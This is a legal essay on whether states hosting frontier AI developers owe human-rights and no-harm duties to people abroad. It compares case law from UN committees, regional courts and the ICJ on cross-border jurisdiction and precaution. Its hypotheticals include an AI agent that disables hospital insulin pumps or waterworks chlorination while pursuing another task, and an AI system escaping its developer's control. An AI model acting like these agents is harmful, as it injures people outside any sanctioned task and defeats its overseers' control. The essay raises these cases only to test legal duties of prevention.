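The UN Human Rights Committee considered a case about companies, *Yassin v. Canada*, in its *Decision adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2017). Residents of Bil'in, a Palestinian village in the West Bank, had lost olive groves and grazing land to an Israeli settlement. Two companies registered in Quebec, Green Park International and Green Mount International, helped build the settlement and sell its apartments. The villagers sued them in Quebec, but the court held that Israeli courts were better placed to hear the case, and the villagers' appeals failed.

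They then complained that Canada had not given them an effective remedy or adequately regulated the companies. They relied on the Covenant's provisions on ill-treatment, freedom of movement, the home and minority culture, but did not claim a violation of the right to life.

Canada objected that it had no jurisdiction of any kind over people in Bil'in. Its officials had done nothing there, and its only connection with the events was that the companies had registered in Quebec, apparently for Israeli tax reasons. It quoted the commentary on the Guiding Principles, according to which states are generally neither required nor forbidden to regulate their companies' activities abroad. Canada also argued that when the Committee encouraged Germany and other states to control their companies abroad, it was inviting them to use a power, not telling them they had a duty to use it.

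The Committee partly disagreed. Because the companies were registered in Canada and paid taxes there, they were within its territory and jurisdiction. The Committee then said that "there are situations" in which a state must ensure that companies under its jurisdiction do not impair Covenant rights through their activities abroad, particularly when the violations are as serious as those the villagers alleged, but it didn't say what those situations were.

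The complaint was still inadmissible, because the villagers had not shown a sufficient link between Canada's obligations, the companies' actions and their own losses. The UN Human Rights Committee lacked information about Canada's rules for the companies, Canada's ability to regulate them effectively, and the companies' exact role and its effects on the villagers. It also lacked information about what Canada could reasonably have known, including whether the consequences were foreseeable.

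Olivier de Frouville and Yadh Ben Achour agreed with the result but criticised the reasoning. They argued that a duty to control companies does not by itself bring the people those companies harm within the state's jurisdiction, and that the majority had not explained how the villagers came within it. They suggested that jurisdiction could depend on whether the state can effectively regulate the company, and whether it actually knows of the company's activities and of the violations that will necessarily and foreseeably result. On this view, a state with enough influence over a company indirectly controls the people affected by its work. In reply to Canada's point about the Guiding Principles, they said that states may sometimes be required to regulate companies abroad even if they are not "generally" required to.

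A claim about frontier AI would be stronger than the villagers' claim on the first condition. The companies in *Yassin* built in the West Bank and had no assets in Canada, whereas a large American developer has its staff and offices in the United States, where government officials can reach them. The second condition would be harder to meet, because a government may know that a model is dangerous without knowing that a death will necessarily result.

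The four cases compare as follows:

| Case | Right to life | Company involved | Jurisdiction over the victims | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Munaf v. Romania* | Among the claims | No | Not in a way that exposed him to a foreseeable risk | No violation |
| *Yassin v. Canada* | No | Yes | Not clearly decided | Inadmissible for lack of information |
| *A.S. and others v. Malta* | Yes | No | Yes | Inadmissible because the relatives had not exhausted domestic remedies |
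| *A.S. and others v. Italy* | Yes | No | Yes | Violation |

None of the four cases involves both a threat to life and a private company. Paragraph 22 of the general comment covers that combination, but these cases do not show how the Committee would apply it to a real death. A claimant in an AI case would have to rely on a failed complaint for the duty concerning companies, and on a case about a government's own rescue service for the finding on the right to life.

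### A model release and a killing abroad

Suppose a developer in San Francisco discovers in testing that a model it plans to release is good at finding flaws in medical devices. The developer tells a government agency, which does nothing. Six months after the release, a man in Nairobi uses the model to tamper with an insulin pump and kill his business partner. Did the release have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the partner's right to life?

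Nobody in the United States could have foreseen this particular killing. That might defeat the claim under the causal test in *Munaf*, because the killing was not a necessary consequence of the release, and most people who used the model harmed no one. But paragraph 22 concerns legislation and similar measures, which governments adopt to guard against types of danger rather than to protect named individuals. It would make little sense to require a government to identify a future victim before it had any duty to legislate. The agency had the test results, which made it foreseeable that someone would misuse the model in this way. A court or the Committee could reasonably regard that as enough.

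"Direct" is a bigger problem, because the UN Human Rights Committee has not defined it in the general comment. On a strict reading, an impact is direct only if no other person's free decision comes between the activity and the death. The killer's decision to tamper with the pump would then defeat the claim. The strict reading has the advantage of keeping the word from being redundant, as it would be if any foreseeable misuse counted as direct.

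On a looser reading, the decisions of other people matter but do not settle the question. *Munaf* supports this reading because the Committee considered whether Romania might be responsible for what other authorities did later. The Italian case gives it weaker support, since the Committee said that Italy's decisions had directly affected the passengers even though gunfire from an unknown boat had started the emergency. But the victims in both cases had been in contact with the state, while the man in Nairobi had never dealt with the United States. The Committee also expects states to protect people from murderers, but it says this mainly about people already within the state's jurisdiction.

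How direct the impact is also depends on how the developer released the model. If the killer used it through the developer's own servers, the developer was still providing the service when he planned the murder, and could have noticed his questions and cut him off. If he had downloaded the model's weights, removed its safeguards and run it on his own computer, the developer could no longer have stopped him. The release would then be much less directly connected to the death, though the death might be just as foreseeable.

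The easiest claim would involve a malfunctioning agent. If an agent on the developer's servers shut down a hospital's insulin pumps while pursuing some other task, and patients died, their families would have a good answer to the objection that someone else had caused the deaths, because nobody would have decided to hurt the patients. The families would still have to show that the danger was foreseeable.

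The families' case would be stronger still if the hospital telephoned an American agency while the agent was disrupting the pumps, and the agency had the power to order a shutdown but waited for hours. As in the Italian case, the government would have received a call for help, known that people were dying and had a means of rescue at hand. The main difference is that treaties specified what Italy had to do when it received a distress call. The closest equivalents for AI are the *Corfu Channel* duty and the duty to warn other states in an emergency, but states have not agreed that either applies to software.

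If a government's own armed forces used the model to select a target abroad, much of this difficulty would disappear, because the attack would be one of the state's "military or other activities" under paragraph 63. The developer's role would hardly matter.

Zimmermann worried that ships would avoid boats in distress. Similarly, if a state's duties depend on what it knows, a government might prefer not to receive developers' test results or answer calls from foreign hospitals. *Yassin* removes some of this incentive, because the Committee asked what information was reasonably available to Canada, not only what Canada actually knew. Requiring actual knowledge, as de Frouville and Ben Achour proposed, would bring the incentive back.

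## Do other human rights bodies accept duties towards people across a border?

The Human Rights Committee asks whether an activity has a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on life abroad, but it has never applied that test to a company whose work killed someone. Other human rights bodies have faced the narrower question of whether people harmed in another country are within the jurisdiction of the state that controls the source of the harm. The question has mostly arisen over pollution. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in 2017 that they are, and the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child adopted the court's test in 2021. The European Court of Human Rights refused to adopt it in 2024.

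Suppose an AI agent on a developer's servers gets into the controls of a waterworks in a neighbouring country and stops the chlorination, and people die of the resulting infections. The host state has no soldiers or officials in that country. Its only connection with the dead is that it could have regulated the developer or ordered it to shut the agent down. The families have a human rights claim against the host state only if that connection is enough to give it duties towards the people who died.

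### The Inter-American test

Colombia asked the Inter-American Court for an opinion because it feared that large construction projects would damage the Caribbean. The request concerned states' extraterritorial jurisdiction under the American Convention on Human Rights, particularly their duties under the rights to life and personal integrity (Papantoniou, 2018).

In *Advisory Opinion OC-23/17* (2017), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights considered for the first time whether the Convention applies outside a state's territory. It accepted the two usual grounds for jurisdiction abroad, control over foreign territory and control over a person, and added a third for damage that crosses a border. People abroad are within the jurisdiction of the state where an activity takes place if that state has effective control over the activity and what happened on its territory caused the violation of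 their rights. The Court reasoned that this state is the one in a position to prevent the damage. The Court included potential victims, so the state owes a duty to people abroad before anyone is hurt.

Here a judge examines how much control the state has over the polluter, rather than over the victim as under the older tests. The host state in the waterworks case would almost certainly meet this part of the test, because the developer's offices and servers are on its territory. The developer's records might also show exactly what the agent did.

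It is less certain that the test covers software. The Court relied on the duty to prevent transboundary environmental harm from international environmental law, so in effect it used the no-harm rule to decide who holds rights under a human rights treaty. A host state could therefore argue that a cyberattack is not environmental harm, which would reopen Kenny's dispute with Coco and Dias about whether the no-harm rule extends to software. The families in the waterworks case might avoid this dispute, because unsafe drinking water resembles the harms that environmental law already covers. The families of patients who died when an agent cut a hospital's power probably could not avoid it.

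The Court also said that states exercise jurisdiction abroad only exceptionally and that judges should interpret such jurisdiction narrowly. Because this was an advisory opinion, the Court did not have to apply the test to a real victim.

### The children's climate complaints

In September 2019, 16 children and young people complained to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child that Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey had done too little about climate change (Tigre and Lichet, 2021, *The CRC Decision in Sacchi v. Argentina*). Some of the complainants had caught malaria several times in a year, and others had gone to hospital with asthma that wildfire smoke had made worse. Those from the Marshall Islands and Palau feared that their countries would become uninhabitable within decades.

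Argentina replied that the children were outside its jurisdiction and that nothing it had done had caused the damage. The Convention on the Rights of the Child protects "each child within their jurisdiction" and, unlike the Covenant, does not mention territory. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child still thought it should interpret extraterritorial jurisdiction restrictively. But it considered that existing decisions of the Human Rights Committee and the European Court concerned very different facts, so it adopted the Inter-American test. It added that the state must have been able to reasonably foresee the harm.

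The Committee found that Argentina had sufficient control because it could regulate the activities that produced the emissions and enforce its regulations. The dissenters in the shipwreck case distinguished between being able to control people and actually controlling them. That distinction matters much less under this approach, because a state with working regulators already controls the source of the emissions.

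Foreseeability was also easy to establish. Argentina did not contest that it had known about the harmful effects of its emissions for decades, and it had signed the UN climate convention in 1992 and the Paris Agreement in 2016. No comparable treaty records what governments know about catastrophic AI risk. The families in the waterworks case would need other evidence, such as the developer's test results or warnings from the host state's own experts.

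The Committee's reasoning on causation is thin. It set out to decide whether there was a sufficient causal link between Argentina's conduct and the harm to the children, but then discussed how serious the harm had to be. It borrowed the International Law Commission's threshold of "significant" harm, and concluded that the harm was foreseeable and that the children had made a preliminary case that it was real and significant. It said that a state remains individually responsible for its own emissions even though many states contribute to climate change, but it did not explain how much Argentina had to have contributed to a harm such as a child's malaria.

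This gap would matter less if a single agent had caused the harm, because the families could trace the damage to one developer. If a criminal had used the model, the gap would matter more, because the Committee did not have to consider how another person's deliberate act affects the causal link.

### Why the children still lost

The Committee dismissed the complaint because the children had not started any proceedings in Argentina. International human rights bodies normally require complainants to try domestic remedies first, so the state has a chance to correct its own failure.

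The children had argued that suing in Argentina would be pointless. They said that *arraigo*, a defence in Argentine law, would bar 15 of the 16 because they neither lived nor owned property in the country. They also complained of delay, citing a river basin where the clean-up had made no significant progress more than 12 years after a court ruling. Argentina answered that several public bodies could sue on their behalf and that court fees were less than 50 US cents. The Committee noted that the children could not name any foreign claimant whom a court had excluded in a similar case. It held that mere doubts about a remedy do not excuse a complainant from trying it.

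Foreign victims of an AI accident would therefore usually have to sue in the host state first, which could take years and cost far more than suing in Argentina would have. But the Committee also said that nobody has to pursue a claim that is bound to fail under domestic law. If the host state's legislature gave developers complete immunity from such claims, victims would lose their domestic remedy but could more easily complain internationally.

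### The European refusal

Six young people from Portugal complained that heatwaves and forest fires threatened their health and lives, and they blamed the emissions of 32 other states as well as Portugal's. They relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects everyone within a state's "jurisdiction", in much the same words as the children's convention. In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, the court's largest formation, unanimously reached the opposite result.

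The court accepted most of the facts that the Committee on the Rights of the Child had relied on. It agreed that states have ultimate control over public and private activities on their territory that produce greenhouse gases, and that there is a causal relationship, though a complex one, between those activities and harm to people abroad. It also recognised climate change as an existential problem for humankind. But it held that none of this justified a new ground of jurisdiction.

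The court's main legal reason was that a state must control the person, not just the person's interests. None of the 32 states occupied any part of Portugal or had agents there who held the applicants in their power. The court acknowledged that the Inter-American Court and the Committee on the Rights of the Child had decided otherwise, but said they used a notion of jurisdiction that its own case law had never recognised.

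The court's main practical reason for rejecting the duty was that it would have no clear limit. Almost anything a government permits at home can affect someone abroad, and greenhouse gases affect everyone. If foreseeable effects were enough to create a duty, each state would owe Convention duties to people practically anywhere in the world, and it could not know in advance how far those duties went. The court thought this would turn a European human rights treaty into a global climate treaty.

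The Climate Litigation Database's *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Other States* records that the complaint against Portugal failed too, because the applicants had not used the remedies available there. On the same day, the court ruled in favour of an association of older Swiss women, holding that Switzerland's climate policy violated the Convention. An association like theirs can therefore claim protection from Swiss emissions for people in Geneva, but people a few kilometres away in France have no such claim against Switzerland. Verfassungsblog's *States' Extraterritorial Jurisdiction for Climate-Related Impacts* (2024) describes the court's refusal to recognise extraterritorial jurisdiction as consistent with its earlier case law, but criticises it for leaving a gap in protection and for diverging from the Inter-American Court and the Committee on the Rights of the Child.

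### Would the duty really be unlimited?

The best reply is that the number of people a state owes a duty to does not determine how much the state has to do. A safeguard that stops an AI agent from attacking waterworks protects both the town next door and a town on another continent. The host state would need to inspect one developer, whether a thousand or a billion people were at risk.

Under the Inter-American test, the state must control the activity, the activity must cause the violation, and the harm must be significant. Even then, the state owes only due diligence. The European Court could have accepted jurisdiction and used these limits to reject weak claims on their merits.

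This reply does not remove the court's concern about the number of potential claimants. A government might need only one safety policy but have to defend it against complaints from every continent, before a court whose judgments bind it. The Convention's text is also a difficulty. It protects people "within" a state's jurisdiction, and that phrase would exclude almost nobody if it covered every foreseeable victim. The Inter-American Court requires the state to have control over the source of the harm, which gives the phrase some meaning, but mostly by excluding activities the state could not have regulated.

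The concern that duties across borders would have no clear limits is weaker for frontier AI than for the climate. People emit greenhouse gases when they heat a house or drive a car, so a duty about emissions affects most of a country's economy. A duty about frontier AI would initially affect a small number of companies, which regulators can identify. Their products could still hurt people almost anywhere, and the European Court might be as reluctant to turn the European Convention on Human Rights into a global AI treaty as into a global climate treaty.

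Even judges who accepted all this would face the court's legal objection, because its requirement of control over the person is not specific to greenhouse gas cases. In the waterworks case, the host state never had control over the victims, so under current case law the court would probably reject their families' complaint.

The European Court does accept some claims from victims outside a state's territory. In 2021 it held Russia responsible for poisoning Alexander Litvinenko in London, because the killers were acting as Russian agents and had power over his life. That precedent would help the victim's family if a European government used an AI agent to kill a particular person abroad, although Litvinenko's killers had been physically present. The court has also held that a state which opens a criminal investigation into a death abroad owes the victim's relatives a proper investigation.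 And if the waterworks families sued the developer in a European host state's courts, they would have a right to a fair hearing. These procedural rights would help the families after the disaster but would not oblige the host state to prevent it.

### Toxic waste in Côte d'Ivoire

In August 2006 the *Probo Koala*, a ship chartered by the oil trading company Trafigura, brought toxic waste to Abidjan, and a local contractor dumped it around the city. By official estimates, more than a dozen people died and over 100,000 sought medical treatment. Three human rights organisations took Côte d'Ivoire to the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights. In September 2023 the court held that the state had violated several rights, including the rights to life, health, a satisfactory environment and an effective remedy. It ordered Côte d'Ivoire to set up a compensation fund and reform its law to make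 companies liable for handling toxic waste.

The ruling shows that a state can violate the right to life by failing to protect people from a foreign company. But the harm occurred in Côte d'Ivoire itself, so the Netherlands is the closer counterpart to a host state. The ship had first tried to unload the waste in Amsterdam, but took it back on board when treatment turned out to be expensive, and the Dutch authorities let it leave. A Dutch court later fined Trafigura for illegally exporting the waste. The African Court had no authority over the Netherlands and did not consider whether the Dutch state owed anything to people in Abidjan.

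Applied to AI, the ruling would give the waterworks families a claim against their own government, for instance if it had ignored warnings about the plant's security. That may be unfair to a poorer country. Ivorian officials could at least have stopped a ship in port and checked the contractor's licence, whereas an AI agent can arrive over the internet from a developer whose test results the government has never seen. The due diligence standard allows for such limits, so the families might lose against their own government because it knew less than the developer's state.

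The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the same charter, has gone further than the court. In a 2015 general comment on the right to life, it said that a state has certain duties to protect life outside its territory. What those duties are depends partly on how far the state controls the perpetrator or the victim. The test of control over the perpetrator is close to the Inter-American test and isn't limited to environmental harm, so it would suit a claim about AI well. But the general comment isn't binding, and the African Court hasn't yet applied it to a company that caused deaths abroad.

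### What the World Court and the UN human rights office leave open

The ICJ did not settle the disagreement in its 2025 climate opinion. It held that climate change can impair human rights, including the right to life, and that states must take measures to protect the climate if people are to enjoy those rights. It was much more cautious about territorial reach, and did not decide whether people who die abroad while a government regulates badly at home are within that government's jurisdiction. In its 2004 opinion on the wall that Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory, it had held that the Covenant applies to what a state does "in the exercise of its jurisdiction outside its own territory". This wording fits an army that governs occupied land, but it does not settle the case of bad regulation at home.

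One passage in the opinion helps foreign victims indirectly. The ICJ held that states must take their environmental obligations into account when they carry out their human rights obligations, and vice versa. A lawyer could use this to defend the Inter-American Court's step from the no-harm rule to human rights jurisdiction. A host state would reply that taking one duty into account when applying another does not change who benefits from either. For now, the customary duty in the same opinion is the safer basis for a claim by the victims' government.

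The UN human rights office (OHCHR) published a report on states' obligations and AI on 18 June 2026, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. According to CADE Project's summary, *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the report says that states must regulate private companies throughout the AI supply chain, including developers. It recommends human rights impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring of systems in use, and supervisory authorities that can investigate companies in higher-risk settings. It also says that a state that cannot effectively reduce a risk should not deploy the system or should prohibit the use.

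These recommendations resemble what the no-harm rule would require of a host state, but in both summaries the office is mostly concerned with how governments and companies treat people inside a country, in areas such as welfare decisions, policing and border control. The summaries mention cross-border risks only in a recommendation that states cooperate to address them and avoid gaps in regulation. Neither summary reports a position on whether a host state owes duties to people abroad. A family in the waterworks case could cite the office on what careful regulation looks like, but would need another authority to show that the host state owed them that care.

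In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said that advanced AI could pose an existential risk and that "countries hosting AI" needed to come together around agreed red lines, according to Prothom Alo's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*. A week later he warned that all human rights were at risk, including the right to life, and said that the leading companies, based mainly in China and the United States, could reduce the risks immediately, as The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI* reports. His call for red lines is a request for new commitments, so it is weak evidence that host countries already owe legal duties to foreign victims.

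### The bodies compared

The last column of this table assumes that the host state has joined the relevant treaty and accepted the body's authority to hear complaints, and that the victims have first tried the host state's courts.

| Body | Test for people abroad | Outcome so far | Likely result for a foreign victim of an AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Committee | Direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the right to life | Violation by Italy over a shipwreck; complaint about Canadian companies inadmissible | Uncertain; best if the state could have stopped a malfunctioning agent and did not |
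| Inter-American Court | Effective control over the source, and a causal link to the violation | Advisory opinion on environmental harm | Reasonable prospects if the court extends the test to software |
| Committee on the Rights of the Child | The Inter-American test, with reasonably foreseeable and significant harm | Jurisdiction accepted; complaints inadmissible because the children had not tried domestic remedies | Reasonable prospects for a child, on the same condition |
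| European Court | Control over territory or over the person, with narrow exceptions | No jurisdiction over the 32 states outside Portugal | Probably inadmissible, unless the state's own agents caused the death |
| African Court | Not decided for harm that crosses a border | Côte d'Ivoire responsible for harm on its own territory | Possible claim against the victim's own state; a claim against the host state is untested |
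| ICJ | Not decided where a state acts at home and the harm occurs abroad | Advisory opinion on the climate | No individual complaint; the victim's government could rely on the no-harm rule |

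## Do these duties apply to AI risks that are uncertain or have never materialised?

Both the no-harm rule and the duty to protect life depend on whether a government could have foreseen the danger. Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and some doubt that the worst outcomes are possible. In a 2022 survey, over a third of the AI researchers who responded said that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Two other researchers estimated a 0.4 per cent chance that anyone would develop transformative AI by 2043. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) cite both figures and argue that states must regulate the risk of human extinction from AI despite the disagreement.

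The law is fairly clear about harm that hasn't happened yet, but much less clear about harm whose probability nobody knows. Engineers can estimate the chance that a new dam will burst even though it never has, and nobody would excuse a government for waiting until the first flood to act. Human extinction by AI has also never happened, but there is no agreed way to estimate how likely it is.

### Breach without harm

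Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, argued that a state can breach the duty of prevention merely by creating a foreseeable risk, but added that no judgment had yet found such a breach without material harm. This is true of the duty to take preventive measures, but in the border road case the ICJ had already found a breach of the duty to assess risks even though no material harm had been proven.

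The ICJ issued its climate opinion two months after Sulyok's article. In Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), the international lawyer Jutta Brunnée points out that the Court considered that a failure to protect the climate can be wrongful "whether that act causes harm or not". A state that wants compensation must still prove that the failure caused it harm, but a state can complain before it can prove harm if it only wants another state to stop neglecting its duty.

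The Human Rights Committee likewise accepts that a state can violate the right to life before anyone dies. A host state therefore can't defend itself just by saying that no AI system has ever caused a catastrophe. A stronger argument would be that the danger is too speculative to require action.

### The argument from precaution

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden answer that defence with the precautionary approach, also called the precautionary principle. Its best-known wording is in the Rio Declaration, which a UN conference adopted in 1992. Under the declaration, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. In climate negotiations a year earlier, small island states had said they could not wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will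 kill us".

The three authors apply this to AI in five steps:

1. Precaution is a general principle of international law. It began with the environment, but treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety have extended it to human health.
2. It has become part of the right to life, so a state must act against grave threats even when the evidence is incomplete.
3. The right to life obliges states to guard people against private companies, and also against threats that no human controls, such as natural disasters and diseases. It therefore covers an AI system that has escaped its developer.
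4. A state owes this protection to people abroad if the threat comes from its territory.
5. States must therefore regulate AI's extinction risk now, without waiting for proof that it is real.

Druzin and colleagues do not specify what form regulation should take, but they point to European Court of Human Rights decisions that require states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities.

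### Is precaution a general principle?

The first step is open to serious doubt. A general principle should be common to national legal systems, and Druzin and colleagues mention that many of those systems adopted precaution first. But most of their evidence is environmental treaties and scholars' opinions on whether precaution is customary law. They also argue that environmental law has always aimed to protect human beings, so its principles suit a threat to humanity. That argument is too broad, since it would extend every rule of environmental law to anything that endangers people.

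Several authorities cited in the article's footnotes suggest otherwise. In 1998, in a dispute over European restrictions on hormone-treated beef, the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) said that precaution "still awaits authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. In 2006, a WTO panel found that the legal debate was continuing and that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. A year later, the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst wrote that in general international law the principle applied only to the environment.

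International courts have since given precaution more weight, mostly by treating it as part of due diligence. The seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) did this in its 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining, and the full tribunal did so again in a unanimous opinion in May 2024 (ITLOS, *Tribunal Delivers Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 31*, 2024). Druzin and colleagues report that the judges said states do not need scientific certainty before they act against marine pollution from greenhouse gases, and must apply the precautionary approach when they exercise due diligence. But the tribunal was interpreting the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, so its opinion is weaker evidence of a customary rule for other fields.

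In 2025 the ICJ held that the duty to co-operate to protect the environment is customary law, but it did not say the same of precaution. It listed precaution, along with sustainable development and equity, among the "guiding principles" for interpreting other rules. The Court said that states "are required" to take appropriate measures where reliable scientific evidence shows a risk of significant harm. Where the science is uncertain, it said only that they "should" not refrain from acting or delay.

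The ICJ then adopted a firmer statement from the 2011 opinion, that a state fails to meet its obligation of due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". This only forbids a government to ignore a credible warning, and does not specify what the government must do after examining it.

Precaution also depends on a duty that already covers the kind of harm in question. The ICJ said that precaution guides the standard of conduct "where applicable", and it was discussing harm to the environment. If Kenny is right that the no-harm rule does not extend to software, precaution cannot extend it. If Coco and Dias are right that it does, precaution helps determine how much evidence a host state needs before it must act.

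### Permission to regulate, or a duty?

Some lawyers think the precautionary principle allows a state to regulate but doesn't require it to. James Crawford, a former ICJ judge, wrote that the principle can imply that regulation is "justified" when the evidence about a risk is unclear. The WTO accepted something similar in a dispute over asbestos, where it held that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a "divergent, but qualified and respected" scientific opinion. A host state that restricted frontier AI on the advice of worried scientists could use this reasoning against a trade complaint, even if most scientists disagreed. But the ruling doesn't oblige a state to adopt such restrictions.

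Druzin and colleagues also consider a much stronger version, in which anyone who wants to carry out a dangerous activity must prove that it is safe. A treaty on the north-east Atlantic provides some precedent. It required states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea to report scientific studies showing that the dumping would not endanger human health or marine life. Druzin and colleagues concede that this version lacks sufficient international support, and the ICJ refused to reverse the burden of proof in the pulp mills case.

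They nevertheless say it would be logical to keep AI products off the market until people fully understand their potential effects, including any existential threat. They also think nobody can yet predict those effects, so this would in practice ban frontier models. Current law much better supports a duty to investigate the danger and respond to the findings.

### How immediate must a threat to life be?

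The second step, from precaution to the right to life, has better support, but again mostly from environmental cases. The Human Rights Committee endorsed the precautionary approach in the paragraph on environmental degradation and climate change in its general comment on the right to life. The Inter-American Court applied precaution to the right to life in its 2017 advisory opinion, also in the context of environmental damage.

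The obvious authority against applying these duties to uncertain AI risks is *Osman v. United Kingdom*, a case about whether the police should have protected a family from a particular man. In 1998 the European Court of Human Rights held that a state breaches its duty in such cases only if it knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person. A possible AI disaster would plainly fail this test, because its date is unknown and no government could identify its victims in advance.

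Druzin and colleagues reply that *Osman* concerns emergencies in policing. In the European Court's cases on dangerous activities, a state must have laws and supervision in place before it can identify a victim. They say these cases, including ones about a waste tip and a reservoir, cover threats that had "yet to materialize". But a methane explosion at the Turkish tip had killed people, and the Russian reservoir had flooded homes, before the cases reached the court. The court was deciding whether governments had neglected well-understood dangers. The cases show that some duties to regulate are not limited by *Osman*, but they do not show that a state must regulate a danger whose existence scientists dispute.

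In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights relied on the precautionary principle when it held that Romania had failed to assess certain industrial risks seriously and to inform the public about them. The court found a violation of the right to private and family life, so the case supports a duty to study a hazard more than a duty to treat every uncertain hazard as a threat to life.

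### Billy v. Australia

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden cite *Billy v. Australia* (2022) to show that a threat can count even if it is 10 to 15 years away. They do not mention that the islanders who brought the case lost their right-to-life claim.

The complainants lived on low-lying islands in the Torres Strait, between Australia and New Guinea. They expected rising seas to make their homes uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years, and said Australia had done too little to cut emissions or protect the islands. Australia argued that the right to life did not oblige it to prevent foreseeable deaths from climate change. The UN Human Rights Committee rejected that argument because threats to life can include the effects of climate change.

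On the facts, though, the UN Human Rights Committee found no violation of the right to life because the islanders had not shown a "real and reasonably foreseeable risk" of physical danger or extreme hardship that could threaten their lives. The Committee also thought that 10 to 15 years could give Australia time to protect or, if necessary, relocate them. Australia had already built a sea wall more than a kilometre long on one island and planned works on others. The islanders did win under Article 17, which protects the home and family life, and Article 27, which protects minority culture, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Billy et al v Australia (3624/2019) Views of 21 July 2022*.

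Opinio Juris' *Why Did the UN Human Rights Committee Refuse Broader Protections* (2022) criticises the majority for giving Australia credit for unfinished projects and for setting the standard too high by relying on an earlier case against New Zealand with different facts. Even if that criticism is right, the Committee applied its own test this way in *Billy*, and the decision favours a government that can show it has taken some action and still has time to act.

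A host state with a testing programme and an emergency plan could make a similar defence about AI, but a state that had done nothing could not. The defence would be less convincing than Australia's, because a government can see the sea rising and measure whether a wall is high enough. If an AI system could escape control suddenly, the state might not have comparable time to respond.

*Billy* also shows how hard it would be to bring a complaint before a disaster. A complainant must be actually affected, or face a risk that is "more than a theoretical possibility". The islanders met this test because floods and erosion were already damaging their islands. Someone who complained about the risk of human extinction from AI could show no such damage, and would be no more exposed than anyone else.

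### Private developers and victims abroad

The third step is the most secure, because the duty to protect life would not exclude an AI system merely because its developer was a private company or had lost control of it.

The fourth step is much weaker. Druzin and colleagues cite *Yassin v. Canada* and the Human Rights Committee's general comment, but the Committee found the complaint in *Yassin* inadmissible. They rely chiefly on the Inter-American Court's advisory opinion, and say its principle "clearly" applies to "any threat to life" from a state's territory, but that opinion concerned environmental damage. Their discussion of threats abroad leaves out the European Court's refusal in *Duarte Agostinho*.

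The case for a duty to prevent human extinction hardly depends on extraterritorial jurisdiction. If AI killed everyone, it would kill the host state's own residents, who are within that state's jurisdiction on any reading of the treaties. The state would owe them the duty, and any precautions it took would also benefit foreigners.

The step matters for lesser catastrophes, which might strike only abroad. Suppose a host state's officials learn that a model could disable an old type of control system that power stations in many poorer countries still use but their own have replaced. A duty owed only to residents would give the host state little reason to act. The people at risk abroad would need a duty that crosses the border, owed either to their governments under the no-harm rule or directly to them under human rights law.

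### The costs of acting too early

According to Druzin and colleagues, the legal scholar John McGinnis argues that regulating AI for existential risk would be a mistake because the benefits of AI are certain and large, while there is no consensus that the risk exists. He would postpone regulation until governments know more. Opponents of a California bill on catastrophic AI risk, which the governor vetoed in 2024, similarly complained that it would force developers to engage in "speculative fiction".

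In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle can be paralysing, because they seem to forbid both regulation and inaction. Precaution might likewise count against both releasing an AI model and withholding it. If a model helps doctors contain an epidemic, delaying its release could lead to deaths. UNESCO has encouraged governments to use AI to protect the right to life, for example against disease outbreaks. Sunstein's objection is about good policy, but it also affects the law, because due diligence requires reasonable measures.

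But Sunstein makes an exception, which he calls the "Anti-Catastrophe Principle". When people face a potentially catastrophic risk to which nobody can assign a probability, regulators may want a large margin of safety, though they should still choose the least costly way of achieving it. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden fairly point out that critics of AI regulation who rely on his general objection tend to leave this exception out.

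Sunstein was recommending a policy, so his principle does not show what states have accepted as law. It also needs a limit on how speculative a catastrophe may be, or governments would have to prepare for every imaginable disaster. The ICJ's requirement of plausible indications could provide that limit.

The Rio Declaration's reference to "cost-effective" measures also reduces the conflict with McGinnis. Testing models, reporting incidents and preparing to shut down an agent cost far less than banning a technology. His argument is therefore strongest against bans and long delays, and weaker against a requirement to gather the knowledge he wants regulators to have before they act.

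### Solar geoengineering as a comparison

Solar geoengineering also poses catastrophic risks that have never materialised. In its best-known form, aircraft would spray particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. This might disrupt monsoons or damage the ozone layer. If the spraying stopped suddenly, temperatures could rise rapidly. No state has deployed the technology, and the UN Environment Programme describes current knowledge of it as "extremely limited".

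Sulyok argues that customary law already limits what states may do with it, even without a special treaty. She sets out three ways to read the duty of prevention:

- States may not develop or deploy a technology that is incompatible with the duty.
- States may develop it if they meet legal safeguards, such as impact assessment and transparency.
- States may go ahead as long as they take reasonable steps to reduce and repair the side effects.

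She rejects the last reading because it would defeat the duty's preventive purpose, and finds strong arguments that deployment would be unlawful. She compares the ban to the prohibitions in the European Union's AI Act, and the safeguards to the Council of Europe's convention on AI. But those limits come from legislation and a treaty, so they do not show that custom requires the same for AI.

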